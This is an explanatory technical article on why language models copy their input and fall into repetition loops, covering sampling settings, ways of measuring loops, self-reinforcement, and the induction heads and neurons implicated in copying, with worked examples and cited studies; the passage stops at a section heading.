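# How repeated structure and long inputs lead language models to copy and repeat

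## What do copying and repetition mean here, and how are they measured?

A language model is a program that continues a text, usually with new text. Researchers have studied two recurring faults, copying, in which a model reproduces long stretches of its input when the user wanted an answer, and repetition, in which it repeats one phrase until it reaches its length limit. Repetition loops have been described since at least 2020, and Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, still report them in the reasoning, tool calls and JSON (a common format for structured data) of openly released models.

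Regularly structured text seems to cause looping. Chen and Wang ran two models with default settings. When prompted for prose, Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 7%. When prompted for structured output, such as tables, logs and lists, they looped in 21% and 16%, respectively. These results are for structure that the model writes, so they don't show whether structure that it only reads, such as an index or a log of past actions, has the same effect. Input length may also matter.

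### How a model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The context is all the text the model receives as input at each step, including what it has already written. A phrase the model has just written therefore affects the next prediction just as a phrase in the user's document does.

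Attention is the part of the calculation that connects a token to earlier ones. A model contains many attention heads, small units that work in parallel. Each head turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To predict the next token, the head compares the latest query *q* with the key *k* of each token so far, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values *v* in those proportions:

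weightᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ weightᵢ vᵢ

Here *d* is the length of the lists. The keys and values of past tokens don't change between steps, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and reuses them. A head can place almost all its weight on one earlier position, and some heads, called induction heads, do this to make the token that followed the current token's last appearance more likely to come next.

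Decoding means choosing a token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Pure sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.08 is chosen about 8% of the time. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. Values below 1 favour the likely tokens further, and 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before drawing. The usual method, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

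The cut-off can remove any chance of leaving a loop. Suppose the token that would continue a loop has a probability of 0.92. Pure sampling leaves an 8% chance of escape at that step, but top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 leaves none, because the looping token alone exceeds the threshold and all other tokens are excluded. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. They filled the contexts of eleven models with up to 200 copies of a sentence or a short structured snippet and computed which passages offered no chance of escape. Between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, stayed locked through the last ten copies under top-p 0.9, while none did under pure sampling.

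Loops also occur without the cut-off, so we can't conclude that it causes them. At a temperature of 0.6 with no cut-off, Qwen3-4B looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 structured runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 40, compared with 59 and 54 under the default settings. At a temperature of 1, the counts fell to 24 and 0. A loop rate is therefore hard to interpret without the decoding settings.

### Three behaviours

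Take three lines from the index of a bird book:

> Auk, great, 14
> Bittern, 22
> Crane, 31

A model that continues this fragment might write "Auk, great, 14". That is copying: a span of the input comes back word for word in the output. It might instead write "Dunlin, 38", then "Dunlin, 38" again, and carry on until something outside the model stops it. That is a repetition loop, and here the recurring line is the model's own, since the input has no dunlin. Or it might write "Dunlin, 38", "Egret, 45", "Fulmar, 52". This is template following. The alphabetical order, the comma and the rising page number persist while the content changes. (Whether the book has anything about dunlins on page 38 is another matter. An entry can be well formed and false.)

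Real output doesn't always fit just one of these categories. A model can copy "Crane, 31" from the input and then loop on it. It can also write "Dunlin, 38", "Dunlin, 39", "Dunlin, 40" and so on into the thousands, which keeps the form and changes the content but doesn't make a useful index. Reflection AI's detector for machine-transcribed documents, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), puts such runaway counting in a separate class from exact repetition and legitimate repeated structure.

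Much repetition is correct. A song has a refrain, a form has labels, a play has the names of its speakers, and a column in a table may need the same country in forty cells. In transcription, the ideal output is entirely copied. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) evaluates DRY, a decoding rule that makes a token less probable when it would extend an exact repeat. Its set of 240 prompts allows for correct repetition by including 20 that call for refrains, names and repeated labels, 20 for exact quotation, and 20 for structured formatting.

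Any remedy has to allow these cases, which is hard to do. In Chen and Wang's tests, models completed more than 90% of requests for verbatim repetition without the DRY rule and about 10% with it. The rule also harms mathematical reasoning, because derivations constantly reuse expressions.

Copying can accompany better answers. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason step by step about arithmetic problems scattered through long filler text. In the case they examined most closely, DeepSeek-V3.2 with inputs of 64,000 tokens, correct answers came with more copying from the passages that held the evidence and less from the filler, so the problem was unselective copying.

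### Measuring copying

Fang and colleagues measure copying by the overlap rate, the share of *n*-word windows in the output that also occur in the input. For an output of *m* words:

overlap rate = (output windows that also occur in the input) ÷ (m − n + 1)

Suppose the input is "the great auk lived on rocky islands" and the output is "we know the great auk lived in flocks". The output has eight words, so it has six three-word windows. Two of them, "the great auk" and "great auk lived", occur in the input. The overlap rate is 2/6, or 0.33.

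Fang and colleagues use three-word windows to measure the overall volume of copying and ten-word windows to find long passages that are very unlikely to match by chance. The choice of window matters most when inputs differ in size. A longer input contains more distinct three-word windows, so an output is more likely to match one of them without any copying. Ten-word windows are much less prone to these chance matches, but they miss copies shorter than ten words. The auk sentence, for example, is too short to contain a ten-word window.

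A high rate can also come from template following. If the input has the entry "first recorded in the county in 1911" and the model writes "first recorded in the county in 1932", four of the five three-word windows match. The rate is 0.80, although the year, the only fact in the line, is new. Loops can make the rate very high or very low. A model that keeps repeating a whole paragraph of the input scores close to 1, because only the few windows that span two copies fail to match. A model that keeps repeating a phrase of its own can score zero. A model that keeps repeating the input entry "Crane, 31" can also score zero, because the entry has only two words and every three-word window includes part of the next copy.

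An overlap rate alone doesn't distinguish useful copying from useless copying. To do that, Fang and colleagues split the input into key evidence and distractors, compute a ten-word overlap rate against each, and divide the evidence rate by the distractor rate. They call the result the grounding ratio. They use generated problems because a person or program must know in advance which passages matter.

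Weidmann and colleagues define the suffix-extension rate as the share of generation steps at which the new token extends a run of at least *L* tokens that has already occurred. If each word of the auk example is a token and the input counts as part of the context, two of the eight steps qualify when *L* is 2. "Auk" extends "the great", and "lived" extends "the great auk", so the rate is 0.25. When *L* is 4, the value used in the main results, the rate is zero.

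Without any remedy, three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had an average rate of 0.124 at *L* = 4, or about one token in eight. Some of that is correct behaviour, because the prompts include the refrains and quotations. The rate also depends on decoding. On two of the models, a temperature of 0.7 with top-p 0.9 raised it from 0.106 to 0.136. Because the context contains both the input and the output, the rate counts copying and looping together.

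### Measuring loops

A file compressor can shrink a loop drastically because so little of the text is new. Programs such as gzip replace a string that has occurred before with a short pointer back to it, so a thousand identical lines take up little more room than one. The compression ratio measures this reduction, but papers define it in opposite ways. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that divides the original size by the compressed size, so high values mean repetition. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the compressed size by the original size, so low values mean repetition. The second convention is more convenient for loops because a ratio of 0.05 means that the text shrank to a twentieth of its size.

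On that scale, the news articles that Shaib and colleagues tested score about 0.38, and human-written summaries of them score about 0.44. Xu and colleagues deliberately provoked loops in two small models and recorded average ratios between 0.04 and 0.11. The gap is wide enough to be convincing, but the figures are not strictly comparable, because Shaib and colleagues compressed many texts joined together, Xu and colleagues compressed single outputs, and text length affects the score. Shaib and colleagues say that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable. Looping runs are usually long, so part of any difference between looping and healthy output may be due to length.

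Compression is also less reliable for indexes and tables. A strict threshold will flag a legitimate table with long labels and few distinct values, because such a table compresses very well. The test can also miss a loop that counts upward, because the compressor can't replace each new number with a pointer to earlier text. Reflection AI therefore applies its compression test to the tail ends of a text and uses a separate signal to detect this kind of counting.

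Other studies detect the repeated span directly and set a threshold for what counts as a loop. Chen and Wang require a span of at least 4 tokens to occur at least 5 times in a row and cover at least 60 tokens in total, so a five-token index line would have to appear 12 times in a row. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, require a 30-token span to occur at least 20 times in a response.

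This rule is strict, but when they relaxed it to 10 tokens and 10 occurrences, nearly all the additional responses it caught were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing one algebraic expression. Smaller changes to the rule hardly affected the results. At temperature 0, the share of looping responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was 0.76 under the chosen rule and between 0.72 and 0.76 under four variants. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.49 under the chosen rule and between 0.41 and 0.51 under the variants. The lowest share for each model came from requiring 60 occurrences, which excludes loops that started late or stopped early.

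Span tests and compressors rely on exact matching, so they don't reliably detect when a model repeats the same point in different words. Xu and colleagues and Weidmann and colleagues both list this as a limitation of their work.

The crudest measure is the share of runs that hit the length limit, the maximum number of tokens an experimenter allows. It doesn't depend on matching repeated text, so it catches counting loops and reworded loops as long as they never end. It also catches output without loops that was too long for the limit. To exclude such output, Xu and colleagues count a run as a loop only if it reaches 2,480 of 2,500 permitted tokens, has a compression ratio of 0.12 or less, and has a type-token ratio (distinct tokens divided by all tokens) of 0.2 or less. Both methods miss loops that end by themselves. Under one of the samplers that Chen and Wang tested, 34 of 1,800 runs contained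 a loop and none reached the limit.

The limit on output length is arbitrary, and it can change the result greatly. Chen and Wang show that the chance of a loop continuing for a given number of further copies is the product of the chances of each copy. If a ten-token line always has a 99% chance of following itself once more, the chance of 50 further copies is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, and the chance of 300 is 5%. If the loop begins at the start of the output, most runs will still be looping at a 500-token limit, but only one in twenty will be at a 3,000-token limit, even though the model is the same.

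## Why does each repetition make the next one more likely?

A loop usually becomes more likely to continue as copies accumulate, although the 99% figure in the last example assumed that the chance stays the same after every copy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this rise in *Learning to Break the Loop* and called it self-reinforcement. Their model is small and old by current standards, but newer models still show the effect. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes a similar test with one sentence about a cemetery, in which the probabilities of the repeated tokens quickly levelled off near 1.

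### Repeating one sentence a hundred times

Xu and colleagues used a model with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They took a sentence, pasted 100 more copies after it, and recorded the probability the model gave each token in each copy, without having the model generate any text. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random words.

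Suppose the sentence is "I love oranges." and the model gives its tokens these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | I | love | oranges | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Second copy | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The average token probability rises from 0.10 to 0.46. The rate of increase is the share of tokens that are more probable than in the first copy, which here is three of four, or 0.75. The winner rate is the share of tokens that became more probable and are also the model's top choice. If another word still outranks "love", only "oranges" and the full stop qualify, and the winner rate is 0.5. The winner rate matters most for greedy decoding, which always picks the model's top choice.

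A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three sets of sentences. With further copies, all three measures rose and then levelled off. The same happened with random strings, so the effect doesn't depend on the sentence making sense.

Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability and found that repetition raised the probability of the initially more probable sentences faster and to a higher ceiling. This helps explain why greedy decoding loops so readily, since the sentences it writes tend to be probable to begin with. When their model continued Wikipedia passages greedily, 44% of the four-word sequences in its output were duplicates, compared with 1.1% in the human text. With top-p sampling at a threshold of 0.9, only 1.4% were duplicates.

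The experiment measures how likely a model is to continue a repeat, and continuing one is easier than starting one. The probability of "oranges" in the second copy is measured after "I love" has already been repeated. Sampling a different word can therefore end the repetition, because the text no longer matches the earlier copies. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier study found that models recover from repetitive text when they sample.

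The repeated material also has to come directly before the prediction. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, placed up to 30 copies of a single word before a blank and measured the probability of that word filling it. When the blank came directly after the copies, the probability rose and levelled off by about 20 copies in the three models tested. When a new clause separated the copies from the blank, the probability rose at first and then usually fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from an average of 0.22 after three copies to 0.07 after 30.

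Wang reports the fall in all 13 models tested this way, but that count is based on the drop from each word's own peak, which by construction can't be negative. The averaged curves are better evidence, and 12 of the 13 began to fall before 30 copies. So a long run of copies makes its own continuation likely without making the repeated word more likely everywhere.

### An explanation from word pairs

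An earlier theory tried to explain loops without any memory of previous copies. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) treated a language model as a first-order Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. A table *B* lists the probability of each step, with a row for each current word and a column for each next word. The *k*th power of *B* gives the probability of getting from any word to any word, including itself, in *k* steps.

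Their measure of repetition adds up loops of every length:

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) ÷ (ζn)ᵏ

The trace, tr, sums the chances that each word leads back to itself. The exponent is 2*k* because a repetition requires going round a loop of length *k* twice. The divisor ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word, so *R* falls as that number rises.

Greedy decoding is the extreme case, where each word has only one successor and ζn is therefore 1. Because the vocabulary is finite, the chain must eventually reach the end-of-text marker or return to a word it has already used. If it returns to a word, it repeats the same path forever.

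Fu and colleagues trace repetition to words with high inflow, which is the sum of a word's probabilities after every possible preceding word. If "the" has a probability of 0.3 after "of", 0.3 after "in" and 0.4 after "on", those three words contribute 1.0 to its inflow. A model can return to a high-inflow word from many other words, and each return can start a loop. The researchers reduced repetition in translation and language modelling by treating word pairs that contribute heavily to inflow as single words.

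Fu and colleagues' theory can't account for self-reinforcement. In a first-order chain, the probability of "oranges" after "love" is the same in the first copy and the hundredth, so the curves that Xu and colleagues measured would be flat. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models with longer memory, but they assume that the rest of the context adds only small random deviations that average zero. This assumption excludes self-reinforcement, which consistently raises the probability of the repeated token and has a stronger effect as the number of copies grows.

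Later evidence also weakens the case for emphasizing inflow. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) applied the merging remedy only to high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive in the training data, and it worked about as well as the full method. Merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs didn't help, so the remedy seems to have worked by removing repetition from the data.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested the idea on existing models under conditions that should favour it. Each model received only two tokens at a time and decoded greedily. The runs started from 96 random pairs of tokens, and the test recorded where each run ended. In 12 of the 13 models with usable results, the most common destination was in the top tenth for inflow. But common words tend to have high inflow anyway. When the destination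 was compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, its inflow stood out in only one model.

The same test suggests that reaching a word and getting stuck on it are separate matters. Models from the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, all trained on the same collection of text, mostly ended up at the line break. The Pythia models then often kept producing line breaks, while the GPT-Neo models almost never did. The test is narrow because it doesn't involve ordinary generation and its results change with more context. When given 16 tokens instead of two, four of six models no longer settled on a single repeating token. Word pairs may help explain where a loop starts, but they don't explain why it becomes harder to leave.

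### When continuing a repetition is a good prediction

Self-reinforcement may be consistent with human writing, even though people rarely repeat a sentence immediately. According to Xu and colleagues, a sentence in Wikitext-103 repeats the one before it only about 0.02% of the time, but that is an average over all sentences. When a text already contains two copies in a row, a model has to estimate the chance of a third, which could be much higher.

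An example with invented numbers shows how much a repetition can raise the probability of another. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is repetitive, like a page of test data or the words of a chant, and that each sentence in it has a 0.9 probability of repeating the previous one. In all other documents, that probability is 0.0002, in line with the Wikitext figure. A predictor is given these numbers but not the kind of document.

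Before any repeat, the predicted chance of one is 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.0002, or about 0.0003. Then a sentence repeats once. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the document is repetitive:

(0.0001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.0002) ≈ 0.31

The chance of another repeat is now 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.0002, or about 0.28. After a second repeat, the probability that the document is repetitive is more than 0.999, and the chance of a third repeat is about 0.90. Further repeats barely change that chance.

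This predictor makes the best possible forecast from the information it has, and the probability it assigns to another repeat still rises steeply and then levels off, as the measured curves do. This happens even though repetition is rare on average. Ordinary documents so seldom repeat a sentence that each repeat is strong evidence that the document is not ordinary.

However, the example predicts the opposite of one of the measurements. A string of random words is far less likely than a normal sentence to recur by accident, so its recurrence should be stronger evidence. Lowering the accidental rate from 0.0002 to 0.000002 raises the predicted chance after one repeat from 0.28 to 0.88. Yet Xu and colleagues found that the probability of improbable sentences rose more slowly. The example could still fit if repetitive documents rarely repeat nonsense, but that would need its own evidence. Xu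 and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the model has learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words last time.

### When the model wrote the repeat itself

The forecast is sound only if the repeats come from the document rather than from the predictor itself. Suppose the predictor is writing the text and by chance writes a sentence twice. This repeat is not evidence about what kind of document it is, so the chance of another should still be 0.0003. If the predictor treats its own sentence like any other text, it will estimate that chance at 0.28, nearly a thousand times too high. It will then probably soon write a third copy, which looks like further evidence that the document is repetitive.

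*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes the general form of this error, called self-delusion. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices without seeing what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the choice of box 1 means the prize is in box 1.

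When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random because it has no information about where the prize is. It then applies the rule it learned to its own choice and predicts with certainty that the prize is in that box. The correct probability is still one half, because a random choice carries no information about the prize, unlike the choice of an expert who knew where it was.

The remedy in theory is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, in the sense used in the study of causation. Write θ for the location of the prize and *a* for the chosen box. Observing the expert's choice changes the probabilities to P(θ | a). Making the choice oneself should leave them alone:

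P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The model can still learn from what happens after it opens the box, for example that there is a frog inside, but not from the fact that it opened the box.

For a language model, the hidden fact might be the kind of document or what its author knew. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, the context contains a statement that Maxwell is the author, and the model may treat it as established. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the error in an idealised setting, and they show that it reduces the error in simple games.

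Neither of these papers measured repetition loops, so the link to loops is an inference. A loop that Xu and colleagues' model produced on its own gives that inference some support. While continuing an article about a lunar crater, the model began to repeat that the crater "is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". The probability of "located" rose with almost every copy, as it did when the researchers pasted the copies in.

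The same case shows a limit of this explanation. According to Ortega and colleagues, the error disappears when the context reveals the hidden fact and shrinks when the context gives strong clues to it. The crater passage was plainly from an encyclopedia, where repeated sentences are very rare, but the model still looped. A general tendency to copy could produce this loop without any mistaken inference about the document.

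In structured input, it matters whether the user or the model wrote the repetitions. If a user's index contains "Crane, 31" three times, those entries are evidence that the index repeats itself. If the index contains it once and the model adds two more, the additions provide no new evidence, even though the context reads the same as if the user had written all three.

### Inserting a word into a conversation

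Speech models provide a more direct test of whether recent output causes repetition. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) played recordings of human conversations, each up to an hour long, to Moshi and PersonaPlex, two models that listen and speak at the same time. Moshi began repeating itself in 26 of 40 runs, and PersonaPlex in 36 of 40. In PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate a repetitive stretch had usually started to appear more often before the stretch began.

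That pattern alone doesn't show that saying a word makes the model say it again, because the topic might make the word likely throughout the conversation. Kim and colleagues therefore forced the models to say "purple", which had not occurred in the previous two minutes. For each model they took 20 conversations that later became repetitive, went back to a point at least 30 seconds before the repetition began, and inserted the word between 0 and 32 times. The model then spoke freely for 20 seconds.

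Neither model said "purple" when it wasn't inserted. In PersonaPlex, the word's share of all words spoken rose sharply up to four insertions and reached 28.4% after 32. In Moshi, its share also rose with more insertions but stayed below 10%. The topic can't explain the increase, because the researchers chose the word and the number of insertions. The effect may be a different size in other conversations, because all of these were heading for repetition anyway. The researchers also didn't test having the other speaker say "purple", so the results don't show whether the models treat their own words differently from words they hear.

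Self-reinforcement can sustain a loop once a word has begun to recur, but a fault elsewhere in the system can make a loop more likely to start. When Kim and colleagues made recently spoken words less probable, repetition disappeared from all 40 Moshi runs. In a separate change, they left word probabilities alone and only stopped the software from discarding the first entry in the key-value cache, which cut the number of repetitive runs from 26 to 4.

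Feedback has a similar effect in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. Some of them feed their previous estimate of the text into each round, a technique called self-conditioning. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening this feedback increased repetition. The repetitive passages also scored better on a common automatic measure of quality, which uses a separate language model to measure how predictable the text is. Once a phrase has occurred several times, the next copy is easy for that model to predict.

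## Which parts of the network do the copying?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which only attention moves information between token positions. Any copying therefore has to pass through attention heads. The heads sit in layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer below. After a layer's heads bring in information from earlier positions, a feed-forward block of simple units called neurons processes each position separately. Researchers have looked for the source of copying in both the heads and the neurons. They best understand a type of attention head called an induction head.

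### The induction circuit

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit made of two heads in different layers. Take the text "The great auk was flightless. The great" and treat each word as a token. The circuit makes "auk" more likely to come next, in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of "auk" now holds two facts: the token here is "auk", and the token before it was "great".
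2. In a later layer, the induction head works at the final position, where the current token is "great". Its query matches any key marked "preceded by *great*". Only the position of "auk" has that mark, so it receives most of the weight.
3. The value at that position carries the identity of "auk", and the head uses it to raise the score of "auk" as the next token.

Without the first step, the induction head could find the earlier "great" but not the word after it. This is why a model with only one layer can't form the circuit.

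Once the model has written "auk", the same steps make "was" more likely, and then "flightless". A single match can therefore lead a model to copy a whole sentence. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones, which fits the earlier finding that even strings of random words reinforce themselves.

The circuit also offers a reason why each copy makes the next more likely. Suppose an induction head gives a matching position 50 times the weight of any other position. The context holds 500 tokens of unrelated text followed by *c* copies of a ten-token sentence. Each copy has one matching position and nine others, so the share of the weight that falls on matches is

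50c ÷ (50c + 9c + 500)

The share is 9% after one copy, 16% after two, 46% after ten and 78% after 100, and it cannot exceed 50/59, or about 85%. These numbers are invented, and a real model has many heads, but the share rises and then levels off, as the measured probabilities do.

An index is harder for the circuit than a repeated sentence because every page number follows a comma. After "Dunlin," the current token is a comma, so a head that matches only that token will spread its weight over all the page numbers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests how Qwen2.5-1.5B tells the commas apart. Chains of previous-token heads can pass information forward one step at a time, so that each position holds a record of several preceding tokens. An induction head can then give more weight to the comma that followed the same word. The researchers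 could decode this longer record from some heads, which shows that it is present but not that the induction heads use it.

Olsson and colleagues also propose a looser version of the circuit that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones. If one bird's name counts as a match for another, the head can make a comma more likely after "Dunlin" even if that name hasn't appeared earlier in the text. That would be following a template rather than copying. They show heads that behave this way, including in translation, but couldn't prove how those heads work.

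### How strong is the evidence for the circuit?

Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning, which they define as a model's improvement at predicting a text as it sees more of it, rather than loops. In small models built only from attention layers, they switched heads off, a method called ablation, and showed that induction heads produce most of this improvement. For large models, they rate their evidence for the same claim as medium and correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that extra layers and feed-forward blocks make the mechanism more complex in larger models.

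In these models, researchers usually identify induction heads with a test instead of tracing the circuit. They show the model a sequence of *N* arbitrary tokens twice. During the second copy, they record how much weight a head places on the token that followed the current token the first time. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 tokens and defines the score as

I = (1 ÷ (N − 1)) Σᵢ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

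Here *a(i, j)* is the weight from position *i* to position *j*. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, *N* is 5 and the second A is at position 6, so the formula uses the weight from position 6 to position 2, which holds the first B. A head with a score of 1 would place all its weight on the correct position every time.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.87 and 0.98 for the best head in each of eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Ablating the best head affected how well the models completed a repeated sequence. Ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer had a similar or larger effect, so the heads are only part of the copying mechanism.

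Induction can account for a small share of attention in ordinary text even when heads score high on random tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measures where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended in passages from four novels. The measurement excludes attention sinks, which the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes as tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little information. Of the remaining attention, 1.7% went to the token after the last occurrence of the current one. A variant that matches on the model's internal state instead of the token accounted for another 1.7%. The preceding token received 8.1%. Novels rarely repeat passages word for word, so the induction share could be much higher in an index or a log.

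Attention is also an unreliable guide to output. In the experiment where a new clause separated a run of copies from a blank, Wang measured the attention from the blank to the copies in four models. In three of them, total attention to the copies grew with their number, even though more copies eventually made the word less likely to fill the blank. Finding that a head attends to earlier copies is therefore weaker evidence that it affects the output than finding that the text changes when the head is removed.

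Ablation experiments suggest that induction heads matter more later in a long context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares them with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. When the researchers ablated 9% of heads, removing induction heads raised prediction error by a growing amount across a context of 4,096 tokens, while the effect of removing function-vector heads largely levelled off. This shows a growing reliance on earlier text, but not necessarily more copying.

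### Do induction heads cause loops?

In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that loops arise when induction heads overwhelm all the other heads. They asked five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a word between 2 and 512 times. The models mostly wrote too many copies, and some ran past the length limit when asked for a large number.

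To find the heads responsible, the researchers used a method called activation patching. They first ran a model on a sequence in which it had to copy a particular token, and then on a corrupted version with a random token in that place. Finally, they ran the corrupted version again but replaced one head's output with its output from the clean run. The head's importance is the share of the correct token's lost score that this replacement restores:

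importance = (patched score − corrupted score) ÷ (clean score − corrupted score)

If the correct token scores 12 in the clean run, 4 in the corrupted run and 6 after patching, the head's importance is 2/8, or 0.25. Wang and colleagues classed the top 2% of heads as induction heads and tracked their share of the total importance. In Qwen2.5-7B, that share rose sharply while the model repeated a word, but it stayed relatively low on two sets of exam-style questions.

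This comparison doesn't isolate the fault. A model that correctly writes "apple" 512 times also has to copy throughout, so copying heads should dominate there too. Comparing runs that stopped on time with runs that didn't would be more informative.

Their stronger evidence comes from weakening the heads. At generation step *t*, they divided each induction head's output by log(t + 2). If the logarithm is natural, the divisor is about 2.5 at the tenth token and about 6.2 at the five-hundredth. They say the model then follows requested counts accurately up to 512, but their results table gives 118.9 for a request for 512, less than a quarter of the target.

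The other results in the table are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Dividing by *t* weakens the heads far more than dividing by the logarithm, so it should suppress more copies, but it gave a higher figure, 186.7. Halving the heads' output throughout didn't stop the runaway repetition. The experiment shows that weakening these heads can end a run of requested repetitions, but not that it restores control over the count.

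The scaling also depends only on how much the model has written, so it would weaken the heads late in any long output, including one that legitimately repeats names or labels. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only slightly, from 2.21 to 2.25, on stories, technical writing and dialogue. But the test doesn't cover learning from examples, where induction heads matter most.

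In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied repetition that the prompt had not requested. They took 100 texts in which Llama-3.1-8B had begun to repeat itself under greedy decoding and ablated heads at the point where the repetition started. Ablating the top 3% of induction heads, about 31 of 1,024, sharply reduced repetition. Ablating random heads also reduced it somewhat, so part of the effect may come from any disturbance that makes the model choose a different word.

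When the researchers ablated more than 3% of the heads, some of the repetition returned. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), ablating the top six induction heads made the output more repetitive, while ablating other heads barely changed it. The increase was largest with about four heads ablated, and GPT-2 medium showed a similar increase. This was a small independent project on old models, so it deserves less weight than the tests on Llama, but it contradicts the view that removing induction heads always reduces looping.

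Timing may explain the difference. Doan and colleagues removed the heads after a loop had begun, when the heads were probably helping to sustain it, whereas the GPT-2 model generated text without them from the start. Induction heads also help a model use the rest of its context, and a model that can't do so may produce common word sequences that lead back to their own beginning. No one has tested this explanation by ablating the same heads in one model before and after a loop begins.

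### Repetition neurons

Ablating neurons allows finer control than ablating heads, because Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons but only 1,024 heads. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui identified neurons that become more active when a model starts to repeat itself and grow more active as the repetition continues. This pattern alone doesn't show whether the neurons cause the repetition or respond to it.

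Doan and colleagues used ablation to find which parts of the network do the copying. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts and averaged each neuron's activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after. They ranked the neurons by how much their activity increased, then tested what the model lost without the highest-ranked neurons in its early, middle and late layers.

The test used five simple classification tasks. In one, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to decide whether a new string had a repeating pattern, like "XHXH", or no repeating pattern, like "ZEWF". The labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to learn the rule from the examples. The table shows the range across the five tasks when the researchers ablated 250 neurons or 31 heads. Recall is the share of patterned inputs that the model labelled correctly.

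| Part ablated | Change in recall | Effect on loops |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition neurons, early layers | within 0.02 of zero | negligible |
| Repetition neurons, middle layers | −0.07 to −0.02 | fewer loops |
| Repetition neurons, late layers | −0.68 to −0.38 | up to 40% less repetition |
| Induction heads | −0.77 to −0.53 | sharply less repetition |

Removing the late neurons or the induction heads reduces loops but also damages the model's ability to learn from examples. The measured losses may overstate that damage. Without the induction heads, recall on the unpatterned inputs rose by 0.03 to 0.38, so the model was giving the second label more often, and this shift may explain some of the lost recall.

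Translation provides a check that doesn't depend on two labels. Ablating late repetition neurons lowered BLEU, a score out of 100 for similarity to a human translation, by between 3.6 and 12 points. Ablating middle-layer neurons lowered it by less than one point. The middle layers therefore look like the better target for ablation, at least in this model.

Doan and colleagues suggest that the induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons, which enforce the repetition. Their main evidence is that ablating both groups did more harm than ablating either alone, and cut recall by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. They found the same trend in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B. But if the neurons depended entirely on the heads, removing the heads would already disable them, and removing the neurons as well would do no further harm. The extra damage fits better with two routes that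 partly work in parallel, or with an ablation that left some induction heads active.

### Can a model tell useful repetition from a loop?

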